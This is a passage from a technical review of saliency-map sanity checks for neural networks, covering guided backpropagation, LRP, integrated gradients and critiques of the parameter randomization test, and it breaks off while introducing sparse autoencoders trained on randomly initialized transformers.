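Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the image, yet its maps are sharp and hardly change when the upper layers are randomized. Nie and colleagues explained this with a theorem about untrained networks. Their network has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. They draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$.

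Let $y$ be one patch, the small piece of the image that a filter covers at one position. On the backward pass, each filter $w_i$ that was active on the patch adds a copy of itself to the map there, scaled by the weight $V_i$ that links it to the chosen class. In the plain gradient, $V_i$ is negative as often as it is positive, so the copies mostly cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the copies with negative $V_i$. With many filters, the average of the rest is

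$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_i, 0)\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0] \;\approx\; \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \times \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

The first factor is the average of $\max(V_i, 0)$, which is the same for every class, so the product does not depend on the class. The second is the average active filter. A filter is active when its dot product with the patch is positive, and random filters that meet this condition are distributed symmetrically around the patch's direction. Their components perpendicular to the patch cancel, so the average points along $y$.

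Eight filters on a two-pixel patch are enough to show how guided backpropagation can roughly copy its input regardless of class. Take two copies each of $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$. For class 1, the first copy in each pair has output weight +1 and the second has −1. The signs are reversed for class 2. On the patch $(2, 2)$, both copies of $(1, 0)$ and of $(0, 1)$ are active. In the plain gradient, the two copies of each filter cancel, giving $(0, 0)$. Guided backpropagation keeps only the copy with positive weight, giving $(1, 1)$ for both classes. On the patch $(2, -2)$, it gives $(1, -1)$. The copy is crude with so few directions, since a patch of $(2, 1)$ would also produce $(1, 1)$, but it improves as filters in more directions are added.

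Nie and colleagues combine the patches and conclude that the whole map is approximately the image $x$, whichever class the user asks about. The approximation to $x$ assumes that all patches have the same length $\lVert y \rVert$. If the lengths differ, a faint patch appears as strongly as a high-contrast one, so the recovered picture has the right content but evened-out contrast.

The number of filters needed to reproduce an image depends on the size of the patch each filter covers. For patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough for a small error. In their experiment, an untrained layer of 256 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, reproduced a photograph of a tabby cat. An untrained network with 4,096 hidden units that each saw the entire image produced only noise. On a smaller image, even 70,000 such units couldn't match a convolutional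 layer with 64 filters. The maps therefore resemble the image partly because convolutional filters cover small patches and partly because of the extra ReLU in the backward pass.

The argument is looser for trained networks because their weights aren't independent random numbers. The first layer of a trained network consists largely of edge detectors. Patches without edges activate few of them and drop out of the map, so the map recovers only part of the image and looks like an outline. Nie and colleagues compared two randomly chosen units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 and found that their incoming weights had nearly the same distribution. They inferred that all units in the layer send back nearly the same picture. Any positive mixture of these pictures would also look nearly the same, so the choice of class would make little difference.

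Two histograms are weak evidence for that inference, but another experiment is consistent with it. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to the start of its last convolutional block and left the layers above that point random. The guided backpropagation map was almost the same as for the fully trained network. When they randomized only the first layer, the map became blurry. Both results match the erratum to the 2018 experiments, which limits the invariance to the higher layers.

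They also slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map was nearly the same for both labels.

### How a backward pass loses the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied a family of methods that replace the gradient with a custom "relevance" score. The best known is layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. It starts from the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below according to how much each contributed, then repeats this down to the pixels. Several of these methods use the $z^+$ rule, which counts only positive contributions. If $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the lower layer and $w_{ji}$ the weight from it to unit $j$ above, then unit $i$ receives this share of unit $j$'s relevance:

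$$Z^+_{ij} = \frac{\max(w_{ji} h_i,\, 0)}{\sum_k \max(w_{jk} h_k,\, 0)}$$

The relevance at the pixels is the product of one such matrix per layer, $Z^+_1 Z^+_2 \cdots Z^+_n$, applied to the starting scores. These matrices have no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix, whose columns all point in the same direction.

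A small matrix shows how fast this can go. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 13 \\ 13 & 14 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that each layer of the backward pass multiplies by $A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$, and that class 1 starts with $(1, 0)$ and class 2 with $(0, 1)$. After one layer the maps are $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, which clearly favour different pixels. After three layers, compared with the sixteen layers of weights in VGG-16, they are $(14, 13)$ and $(13, 14)$, which a viewer couldn't tell apart. The cosine of the angle between the two maps, which is 1 when they point the same way, is 0.80 after one layer, 0.976 after two and 0.997 after three.

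The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone. Multiplying on the right by another non-negative matrix gives non-negative combinations of those columns, which stay inside the cone, and each multiplication tends to narrow it. Negative entries can prevent this narrowing. For example, every power of $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ has columns at right angles.

A fully converged matrix product has the form $C = c\,\gamma^T$, with $c$ and $\gamma$ fixed vectors. For any signal $v$ from the layers above, $Cv = (\gamma \cdot v)\, c$. Everything those layers computed, including the choice between "cat" and "dog", affects only the number $\gamma \cdot v$, which scales the fixed map $c$. Software rescales a map before displaying it, which removes this number's magnitude and leaves at most its sign. Randomizing the last layer therefore changes nothing a user would see, except possibly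 the map's sign.

The theorem applies to infinitely long products and excludes cases where the matrices approach a matrix with a zero column or two perpendicular columns. Fully connected layers meet the conditions. Filters of 1 by 1 pixel never mix positions, so convergence happens separately at each position. Larger overlapping filters spread it across the image more slowly. To test the speed of convergence, Sixt and colleagues simulated a chain of random non-negative matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. After seven multiplications, the columns were identical up to the computer's rounding error.

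The researchers then tested trained networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on 200 images. Seven methods gave nearly the same map after the later layers were randomized: LRP with the $z^+$ rule, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop, PatternAttribution, the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and RectGrad. When the researchers compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class, the structural similarity was very close to 1 for the failing methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

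To follow the loss of information layer by layer, they also started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and measured the cosine similarity between the two results at each layer. For every failing method, the similarity rose to at least 0.99.

The theorem covers only some of these failures. Guided backpropagation, the deconvnet and RectGrad apply a ReLU to the backward signal, so their backward passes aren't plain matrix products, and Sixt and colleagues cite Nie and colleagues' analysis for these methods. They couldn't prove convergence for PatternAttribution and relied on measurements from a single set of matrices. While rerunning the 2018 tests, they also confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomized.

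DeepLIFT was the only modified method that passed. It compares the network's activations on the image with those on a reference input, such as a blurred copy, and tracks positive and negative relevance separately. At each layer, relevance that passes through a negative weight changes sign, so the two keep mixing. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, two separate chains remained, and DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. This is stronger evidence than the list of failures, because they changed only the suspected cause and the predicted failure appeared.

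DeepLIFT passes this test but may still have the other problems. Kokhlikyan and colleagues point out that it normally multiplies by the input's difference from the reference, so the image itself can still be visible in the map.

Others had noticed that these maps ignored the class and had proposed repairs. One repair subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. Another uses a rule with negative entries in the fully connected layers and keeps the original rule in the layers below. Sixt and colleagues found that the second repair made VGG-16 maps change under randomization, but mostly by brightening or dimming whole regions while the fine detail stayed the same. It did not fix the failure on ResNet-50.

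They also suggested revisiting Deep Taylor Decomposition, the theory that several of these methods cite as their justification. It explains a layer's output by comparing the input with a nearby "root point", which must lie in a region where the network is linear. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) computed such points for a small untrained network and found that some lay outside the required region.

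The same insensitivity still appears in new methods. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from the SplitLRP method kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized. Structural similarity fell to between 0.45 and 0.56, so reporting only that measure would have made the method look sensitive.

### Why the maps look like reasons

In each of these cases, the image and the architecture largely determine the shape that a person sees and takes for the network's reason. When a method multiplies by the image, a user can bring out what the map shows about the network by dropping the multiplier. But with guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule, most of the information about the class is lost before the signal reaches the pixels, so changing the display can't restore it.

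Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) interpret the maps more charitably in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They show that guided backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition all discard negative terms during the backward pass, which brings the map closer to the input. Their version of the image-recovery theorem requires only that the weights have no preferred direction, not that they are normally distributed. They conclude that the maps show which information in the input the network uses to decide.

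That may fairly describe what trained lower layers let through. But by their own theorem, a map close to the input also comes from a random network, which has learned nothing it could use to classify the image. Even in a trained network, we can't tell which class a patch counted towards just from knowing that it got through.

Sixt and colleagues also ask why so few people had noticed. They point to the lack of a known correct map and to the standard datasets, which mostly show one object per image. A map that ignores the class will still highlight that object.

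## 2018 to 2024: objections to the tests, and methods that pass and still fail

Sundararajan and Taly published the first objection, *A Note About* (2018), within months of the workshop paper in which Adebayo and colleagues had reported that saliency maps barely depended on a network's weights. They defended only integrated gradients, a method both had helped to invent, using MNIST digits. They argued that the workshop results did not show the method's maps to be untrustworthy, but did not claim to show that the maps are trustworthy.

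### Signs and black pixels

Their first point was about the ties that black pixels create between any two integrated gradients maps of the same digit. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. If a share $z$ of the pixels is black and the absolute scores at the other pixels are unrelated, the correlation comes to about

$$\frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}$$

which is 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80% are. So the workshop paper's value of nearly 1 is what two unrelated networks would produce.

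Sundararajan and Taly recomputed the correlation over the non-black pixels only, averaging over 50 digits. It dropped sharply once the output layer had random weights, then levelled off around 0.4. The remaining correlation comes from multiplying by the image. When they multiplied a digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers, the products had an average correlation of 0.424. The correlation over all pixels fell to 0.0 when they kept the signs of the scores. They also drew positive and negative scores separately, and parts of a handwritten 8 flipped from positive to negative as the randomization moved down through the layers.

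The conference version of Adebayo and colleagues' paper, published that October, partly addressed the objection by reporting the rank correlation both with and without signs. Sundararajan and Taly seem to be right about the numbers, since the signed scores of integrated gradients do depend on the weights. But they conceded that people look at the maps instead of reading the scores, and that a careless display can lose information the scores contain.

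Maps that contain no information about a network can also easily have a signed correlation of zero. For example, multiplying each pixel of a photograph by +1 or −1 at random, with new signs for each network, produces maps whose pairwise signed correlation averages zero.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues found another reason why a map might change. On photographs, where integrated gradients had kept the image's outline (on text it had not), they also measured infidelity, the error in a map's prediction of how the network's output responds to a small disturbance of the input. For an Inception network, average infidelity rose from 2.8 to about 12.7 million after three steps of randomization. In BERT it stayed close to zero throughout. They think random weights made the Inception network a less smooth function, so its gradients became noisier and a sum over a limited number of steps approximated the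 integral badly. Some of the change in a map may therefore come from the roughness of the random network, not from the loss of what the trained one had learned.

### The task as a confounder

Adebayo and colleagues ran their tests on standard datasets, where most pictures show a single object and the label names it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that using these datasets could make a good method fail. An untrained convolutional network already responds to the shape of a digit. The correct map for a trained digit classifier also highlights the digit, because nothing else is in the picture. The two maps can then look alike even if both are correct.

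They put the argument as a causal graph with four variables. The task $T$ is a distribution over images and labels. It determines which images $X$ appear and, through training, what the model $M$ has learned. The saliency map $S$ depends on $X$ and $M$. The parameter randomization test tries to measure the effect of $M$ on $S$, but $T$ influences the model and, by way of the images, also the map. It confounds the comparison, much as age confounds a comparison between patients who chose a drug and patients who didn't. The standard remedy is to compare within each task and then average over the tasks:

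$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\; P(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random network with the same architecture, and $\Lambda(x)$ is the model's effect on the map for image $x$. Adebayo and colleagues' test is the special case in which $T$ includes only natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason to limit $T$ this way and built three tasks of their own.

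In the first, they deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with probability ½ and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones, which it did perfectly. Its guided backpropagation maps for whole digits looked very different from those of a random network. Suppose this task and the standard one are equally likely. Half of the modified task's images are whole digits, so a whole digit comes from the standard task with probability 2/3 and from the modified one with probability 1/3. For guided backpropagation, the first difference in the sum is about zero and the second is not, so $\Lambda(x)$ isn't zero either.

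The second task added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to classify the added shape, if any, and another to classify the digit, each with a test accuracy of 0.99. The correct maps are known because a network can do well only by using the right object. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both produced visibly different maps for a random network.

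The third task used TinyImageNet, a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Each input showed two photographs side by side in random order, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and one from another five that included baboon. The label was always the class from the first group. A pretrained ResNet-18, another convolutional network, reached an accuracy of about 0.77 after further training on these pairs. Both methods then highlighted only the espresso, while their maps for the network before this training and for a random network covered both photographs.

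These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network, which Adebayo and colleagues had already withdrawn in their erratum. They don't test the narrower claim that it ignores the upper layers and therefore the class, because Yona and Greenfeld never randomized the upper layers while keeping the lower ones trained. A network that has to disregard the baboon can learn to do so in its lower layers. Guided backpropagation would then show the espresso whichever class the user asks about, because little else gets through those layers. The evidence is also limited to a few images judged by eye.

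The confounding also doesn't help someone who uses the maps on ordinary pictures. If the correct map for a junco photograph is the bird's outline for both the trained network and the random one, a method that produces that outline is correct, but an auditor still can't use the map as evidence of what training did.

Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the check may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods passed on their tasks. They suggested comparing methods on constructed tasks where the right answer is known. Chaszczewicz treated a failure as specific to a combination of method and task, in which the architecture alone is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation.

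Sanity-check results also depend on the model being explained. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad versions of both on three object detectors. They scored by hand how much the maps for 15 detections reacted to randomization. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and the two versions of integrated gradients scored 5. The researchers concluded that the result depends more on the detector than on the method. One reason is that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has no negative signals to discard and becomes the plain gradient. Another is that the randomized Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard artifact, and structural similarity stayed high because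 the pattern repeated, although its centre had moved.

### What a half-random network still does

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, by Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), is the most detailed criticism. Several of them had helped to develop LRP, one of the disputed methods. They began with an experiment on three networks and the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They replaced the 30 regions that a map scored highest, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy of the image and recorded how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP found the important regions substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients did, yet guided backpropagation does worse than these three in the parameter test.

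Part of their explanation is that randomizing the top of a network leaves a good deal of its behaviour in place, so that even a perfect map should keep some of its structure. Write the network as

$$f(x) = g\big(\phi(x),\, \theta_R\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and $g$ for the upper layers, whose weights $\theta_R$ are random. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to some pixel, then $f$ can't respond to it either, whatever $g$ does, and a correct map has to score that pixel near zero both times. Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12, randomized the rest with five different seeds and drew LRP maps. A lake surface, an area of grass and bare skin were irrelevant before and after. A fish's outline, a flagstick and a golf ball stood out before and after.

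Networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, have a further constant part. Binder and colleagues approximate such a network by

$$\hat f(x;\theta_R) = A(x;\theta_R) + B(x)$$

in which $B$ travels through the skip connection and doesn't depend on the random weights at all. They randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34 and compared the 1,000 class scores before and after for three images. The scores were strongly related. The LRP map hardly changed, and when they split it in two, the part that came through the skip connection was the same as before while the weaker part that came through the random layer was quite different. A method that passed this version of the test with a completely new map would be wrong about the network.

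Their last argument covers any ReLU network. Random weights have no preference for particular inputs, so the units that were most active below the random layers will probably contribute most above them as well. Take 10 units whose activations are at least five times those of 40 others, and give all 50 random normal weights with mean zero. Binder and colleagues' theorem bounds the chance that the 40 weak units together outweigh the 10 strong ones, when the strong ones' total is positive:

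$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{5}{\sqrt{40/10}}\right) \approx 0.12$$

The strongly active regions therefore still dominate in about seven-eighths of cases or more, so the same regions tend to stay bright in maps from methods that score inputs by their contributions.

These objections show that the right amount of change is often less than the maximum, but they don't explain maps that hardly change at all. Under Binder and colleagues' argument, the upper layers can still reweight whatever the lower layers detect and turn evidence for a class into evidence against it, and a correct map should reflect that. Skip connections and large activations also don't explain the loss of class information that Sixt and colleagues measured on the backward pass. Binder and colleagues write that the mismatch is worst when the test drops the signs.

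The occlusion result can also be read less favorably. Blurring the only object in a photograph lowers the score for its class, so a map that outlines the object will do well even if the method would produce the same map for every other class. On this reading, occlusion measures whether a map finds pixels that matter, while the parameter test measures whether the map depends on what the upper layers do with them, and a method can do well on the first and badly on the second. Binder and colleagues concede that blurred patches make an image partly implausible, but they point out that occlusion at least examines the network people will use, while the parameter test examines one with random top layers, which nobody deploys.

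They accept the 2018 paper's premise that changing the weights should change the explanation. They advise using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization had an effect, and never to rank two methods that both pass.

### How noise passes

Ranking goes wrong because the similarity measures reward noise. In the formula for SSIM, the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ between two windows appears only in the numerator. Binder and colleagues prove that if the means and variances stay fixed and the covariance can't be negative, the expected size of the SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, and that it is then at most

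$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2}$$

If scores run from 0 to 1, with the usual constant $c_2 = 0.0009$, and every window has a variance of 0.04, two maps of pure noise get an SSIM of at most $0.0009/0.0809 \approx 0.011$. Under the same assumptions, a faithful method's windows might correlate at 0.5 before and after randomization, because the network has only partly changed. The covariance is then 0.02, and with equal means the SSIM is $0.0409/0.0809 \approx 0.51$. Since the test rewards low similarity, it ranks the noise above the faithful method. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and mean squared error.

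Adding noise can also make a failing method pass. Suppose the maps before and after randomization have correlation $r$. Adding independent random noise to each map, with $k$ times the map's standard deviation, lowers the correlation to $r/(1+k^2)$. With $r = 0.95$ and $k = 2$, the correlation falls to 0.19, but the noise adds no information about the network.

This casts some doubt on how well the plain gradient scored, because the gradients of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise. The gradient isn't random, and the test correctly found that it depends on the weights. But its lower similarity is no reason to call it a better explanation than a smoother method that also changes when the weights change.

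*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two repairs, which also appear in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). The smooth version of the test computes maps for $N$ slightly perturbed copies of the input and averages them before comparing. If the noise is independent from copy to copy, averaging divides its variance by $N$, so the correlation in the example above becomes $0.95/(1 + 4/N)$. With 50 copies that is 0.88, and the method no longer passes because of its noise. Averaging would not remove speckle that is the same in every copy.

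The efficient version does away with the comparison between two maps. It measures how complex a map is before and after the whole network has random weights, using the entropy

$$\xi = -\sum_b p_b \log_2 p_b$$

where $p_b$ is the share of pixels whose scores fall into bin $b$. Take a map with eight pixels, six in the lowest bin and two in the highest. Its entropy is 0.81 bits. If randomization spreads the pixels evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 2 bits, and the method passes. A program that paints random dots has the same high entropy both times, so it no longer passes, and neither does a method that redraws the image whatever the weights are.

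Randomizing the whole network at once also avoids the question of which layers to start with. Even with these repairs, the model and the task still influence the results, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* lists among the known flaws. A rise in entropy shows that the trained network's map was more orderly than the random network's, not that it was correct, and a random network that is merely a rougher function could produce the same rise.

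### Competition between labels

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, changed the method instead of the test. They started by observing that gradient times input gives a map for every class, and that the same pixels often light up in several of these maps. In their examples, a handwritten 3 is clearly visible in the maps for other digits as well as in the map for "3".

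Their remedy makes the classes compete for each pixel. The chosen class keeps a pixel with a positive score only if no other class gives that pixel a higher one, and a pixel with a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. Every other pixel becomes zero. Suppose that four pixels have these scores:

| Pixel | Score for "3" (chosen) | Score for "5" | Score for "7" | Final map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
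| A | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| C | −3 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| D | −2 | −4 | 1 | 0 |

Pixel A counts in favour of "3", but it counts even more in favour of "5", so it does little to explain why the network predicted "3".

In a random network no class has an advantage, so the chosen class rarely wins a pixel. Gupta and Arora put the probability that a pixel becomes zero at $1 - 1/k$ for $k$ classes. Since the chosen class can win with either the highest or the lowest score, $1 - 2/k$ is closer, but with 1,000 classes the map is almost blank by either estimate. In their tests on VGG-19, randomizing any single layer emptied the map, while ordinary gradient times input still showed the bird. On MNIST with shuffled labels, the digit disappeared. The same competition removed much of the bird from LRP maps on VGG-16.

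Comparing classes is a sensible way to ask why the network chose one over another, so the change has some merit. But the method passes almost entirely because of the arithmetic of random scores, and it would pass even if the pixels it kept were the wrong ones for the trained network. Gupta and Arora report that its maps for the trained network are comparable in quality to the old ones, but this is again a judgement by eye. They end by asking for subtler checks that disrupt the network less.

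In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues gave networks known defects and tested whether saliency maps would reveal them. The maps revealed that one network relied on a spurious background, but they didn't reliably identify training examples with wrong labels. Methods that modify the backward pass again failed to reveal random weights in the upper layers. Human participants failed to pick out defective networks from the maps and relied mainly on the networks' predictions.

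### Passing the test and failing the question

Integrated gradients passes the parameter test if the signs of its scores are kept. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether people can use those scores to answer practical questions, such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise the predicted chance of a loan, or whether altering the watermark on an X-ray would change the diagnosis.

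Their theorem is about a user who looks at one input $x$ and wants to know how the model behaves as a single coordinate $x_j$ moves by up to $\delta$ in either direction. The user has two candidate behaviours in mind, for example "the output rises" and "the output falls", and decides between them from the scores alone. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first candidate, and sensitivity the probability of correctly switching to the second, each for the least favourable model. The result is

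$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, and always giving the same answer scores 1 on one and 0 on the other, so nobody can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem requires the method to be complete and linear, where linear means that if the model is a sum of functions of one coordinate each, a coordinate's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients satisfies both conditions, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that divides a model's output among its inputs. The baseline must put some weight on values of $x_j$ more than $\delta$ away from the actual one. A black baseline does this for a bright pixel but not for a black one. The possible models must include functions that follow any chosen behaviour within $\delta$ of the actual value and consist of two linear pieces outside that range. ReLU networks of moderate size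 meet this condition, but linear models do not, and most methods give the right answer for them.

Functions of a single input are enough to see why the theorem holds. Let $x = 3$, $\delta = 1$ and the baseline be 0, and compare

$$f_0(x) = \begin{cases} -x/2 & x \le 2 \\ x - 3 & x > 2 \end{cases} \qquad f_1(x) = \begin{cases} x/2 & x \le 2 \\ 3 - x & x > 2 \end{cases}$$

Completeness fixes the score at $f(3) - f(0) = 0 - 0 = 0$ for both functions, although the first rises around $x = 3$ and the second falls. The function that is zero everywhere also gets a score of 0. A score of zero therefore can't be used to tell whether the output rises, falls or stays constant near $x = 3$. Bending the function between the baseline and $x$ can produce any other score without changing the function's behaviour near $x$. The plain gradient at 3 distinguishes the three functions, with values of 1, −1 and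 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects sensitivity if the changes are small enough.

The theorem concerns the least favourable model, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in simple functions and trained networks. For functions of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they show that under mild conditions on the baseline a complete and linear score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well the scores predicted the effect of changing one input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a small linear model around the input, sometimes did much better. On the three image datasets every method was close to guessing,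 including the plain gradient, which had passed the sanity checks in 2018.

The image result comes from a harsh test, because a single pixel usually makes almost no difference to a classifier, and people inspecting a map care more about regions. Binder and colleagues occluded regions and found that some maps do locate important ones. Still, the theorem and the experiments together show that a map can depend on the weights without predicting what will happen if a given input is changed.

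Bilodeau and colleagues suggest asking the network directly. If a model's output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in its input, then $n$ evaluations at random nearby points never raise a false alarm, and they detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, a change of 0.05 in the input and an effect of 0.01, five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. That is feasible for ten pixels but not for a whole image, so the user needs to know in advance which inputs to test.

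### What researchers dropped and what they kept

The 2018 paper did not drive any of the main methods out of use. Later work supports Adebayo and colleagues' rejection of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM for explaining why a network chose one class over another. Researchers still kept using guided backpropagation, as Padmanabhan and colleagues did with object detectors in 2023. The inventors of integrated gradients and LRP defended those methods. The critics mostly agree that nobody should assume a method works because its maps look convincing, and the parameter test has become a routine step in papers that propose a new method.

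Even when the test is used routinely, a paper can read the result generously. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies it to maps that compare a picture of a bee with one of a fly. Randomizing layers from the top down or from the bottom up gave correlations between −0.18 and 0.30. In the runs that randomized one layer at a time, randomizing the fourth layer left a correlation of 0.92, so the map hardly depended on that layer. The paper still concludes from the low values elsewhere that the maps depend heavily on the model. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, the correlations drop below 0.5 when the last layer has random weights and then stay level as more layers are randomized, so it is unclear how much the maps depend on those other layers.

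*GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) applied the test more carefully. It describes a tool for developers of weather and ocean models that relies on integrated gradients and gradient times input, the two methods that had neither clearly passed nor clearly failed in 2018. The researchers tested both methods on their own weather model. They compared maps using the Pearson correlation, because most scores in these maps are almost zero, which would inflate a rank correlation. They compared the trained model's maps with those of five randomized copies. They also compared the randomized copies' maps with one another and every map with the raw input, which the original test did not do. In their main example, a hurricane forecast, the randomized models' maps resembled each other more than they resembled the trained model's. The maps' spatial patterns had almost nothing in common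 with the input, though the ranking of variables partly followed the size of the input values. Tests on 100 other predictions gave similar results.

Lucatelli and colleagues then set each of the 166 input fields, one at a time, to its average. The prediction changed most for the fields to which integrated gradients had given the largest share, and input size alone predicted these changes less well. This does not contradict the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns how the output reacts to small changes near the actual value. Lucatelli and colleagues also used the average as the baseline, so their test moved each field to exactly the point from which integrated gradients measures contributions, and the scores are informative about the effect of that change. The tool gives users the map as a source of hypotheses. For a badly predicted rainfall total, it suggested that the model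 was relying on large-scale circulation instead of local moisture and wind, which a developer could then test.

Chaszczewicz observes that explanation methods are still being considered for high-risk decisions, such as those in healthcare, despite their published failures, and cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as a way to justify their decisions. A doctor who uses a saliency map to justify a decision is using it for verification, and neither a pass on the parameter test nor a good-looking map is enough for that.

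## 2023 to early 2026: interpretable features in randomly initialized transformers

A saliency map describes how one input affects one output. Researchers who study language models often want a list of the concepts that a network represents while it processes text. From 2023 on, a popular tool for this was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a larger network's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Each SAE unit, together with its direction, is called a latent. In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied a version of the parameter randomization test to SAEs. They trained SAEs on language models with random weights, and the latents scored about as well as those from trained models on a standard measure of interpretability.

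### More features than dimensions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token, based partly on the tokens before it, and adds it to the token's list. This running total is called the residual stream. In Pythia-6.9B, the largest model Heap and colleagues used, it has 4,096 numbers per token.

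A single unit usually responds to several unrelated things, so its value doesn't stand for one concept. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network holds many more features than it has dimensions. This is possible when only a few features are present at any moment, because each feature can then have its own direction even though the directions overlap.

Three features fit into two dimensions in this way if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

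$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Suppose only feature 2 is present, with strength 2. The activation is then $x = (-1, 1.73)$, and its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. If we set negative values to zero, we recover feature 2 with strength 2. If features 2 and 3 are both present with strength 2, the activation is $(-2, 0)$, and each shows up at half strength. If all three are present with strength 2, they cancel and the activation is zero. So superposition works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

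### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to undo superposition without anyone telling it what the features are. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, write the standard version as

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The encoder $W_E$ turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $h$, with one number per latent. Each column of the decoder $W_D$ is one latent's direction, and the decoder adds up these columns, weighted by $h$, to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The vectors $b_E$ and $b_D$ are biases. Training lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the latents' activations, weighted by $\lambda$.

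In the example above, let the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns be the three directions, with no biases. The encoder turns $(-1, 1.73)$ into $(0, 2, 0)$, the decoder turns that back into $(-1, 1.73)$, and the loss is $2\lambda$.

Heap and colleagues used the TopK SAE, a variant that replaces the penalty with a hard limit. For each token, it keeps the $k$ largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero.

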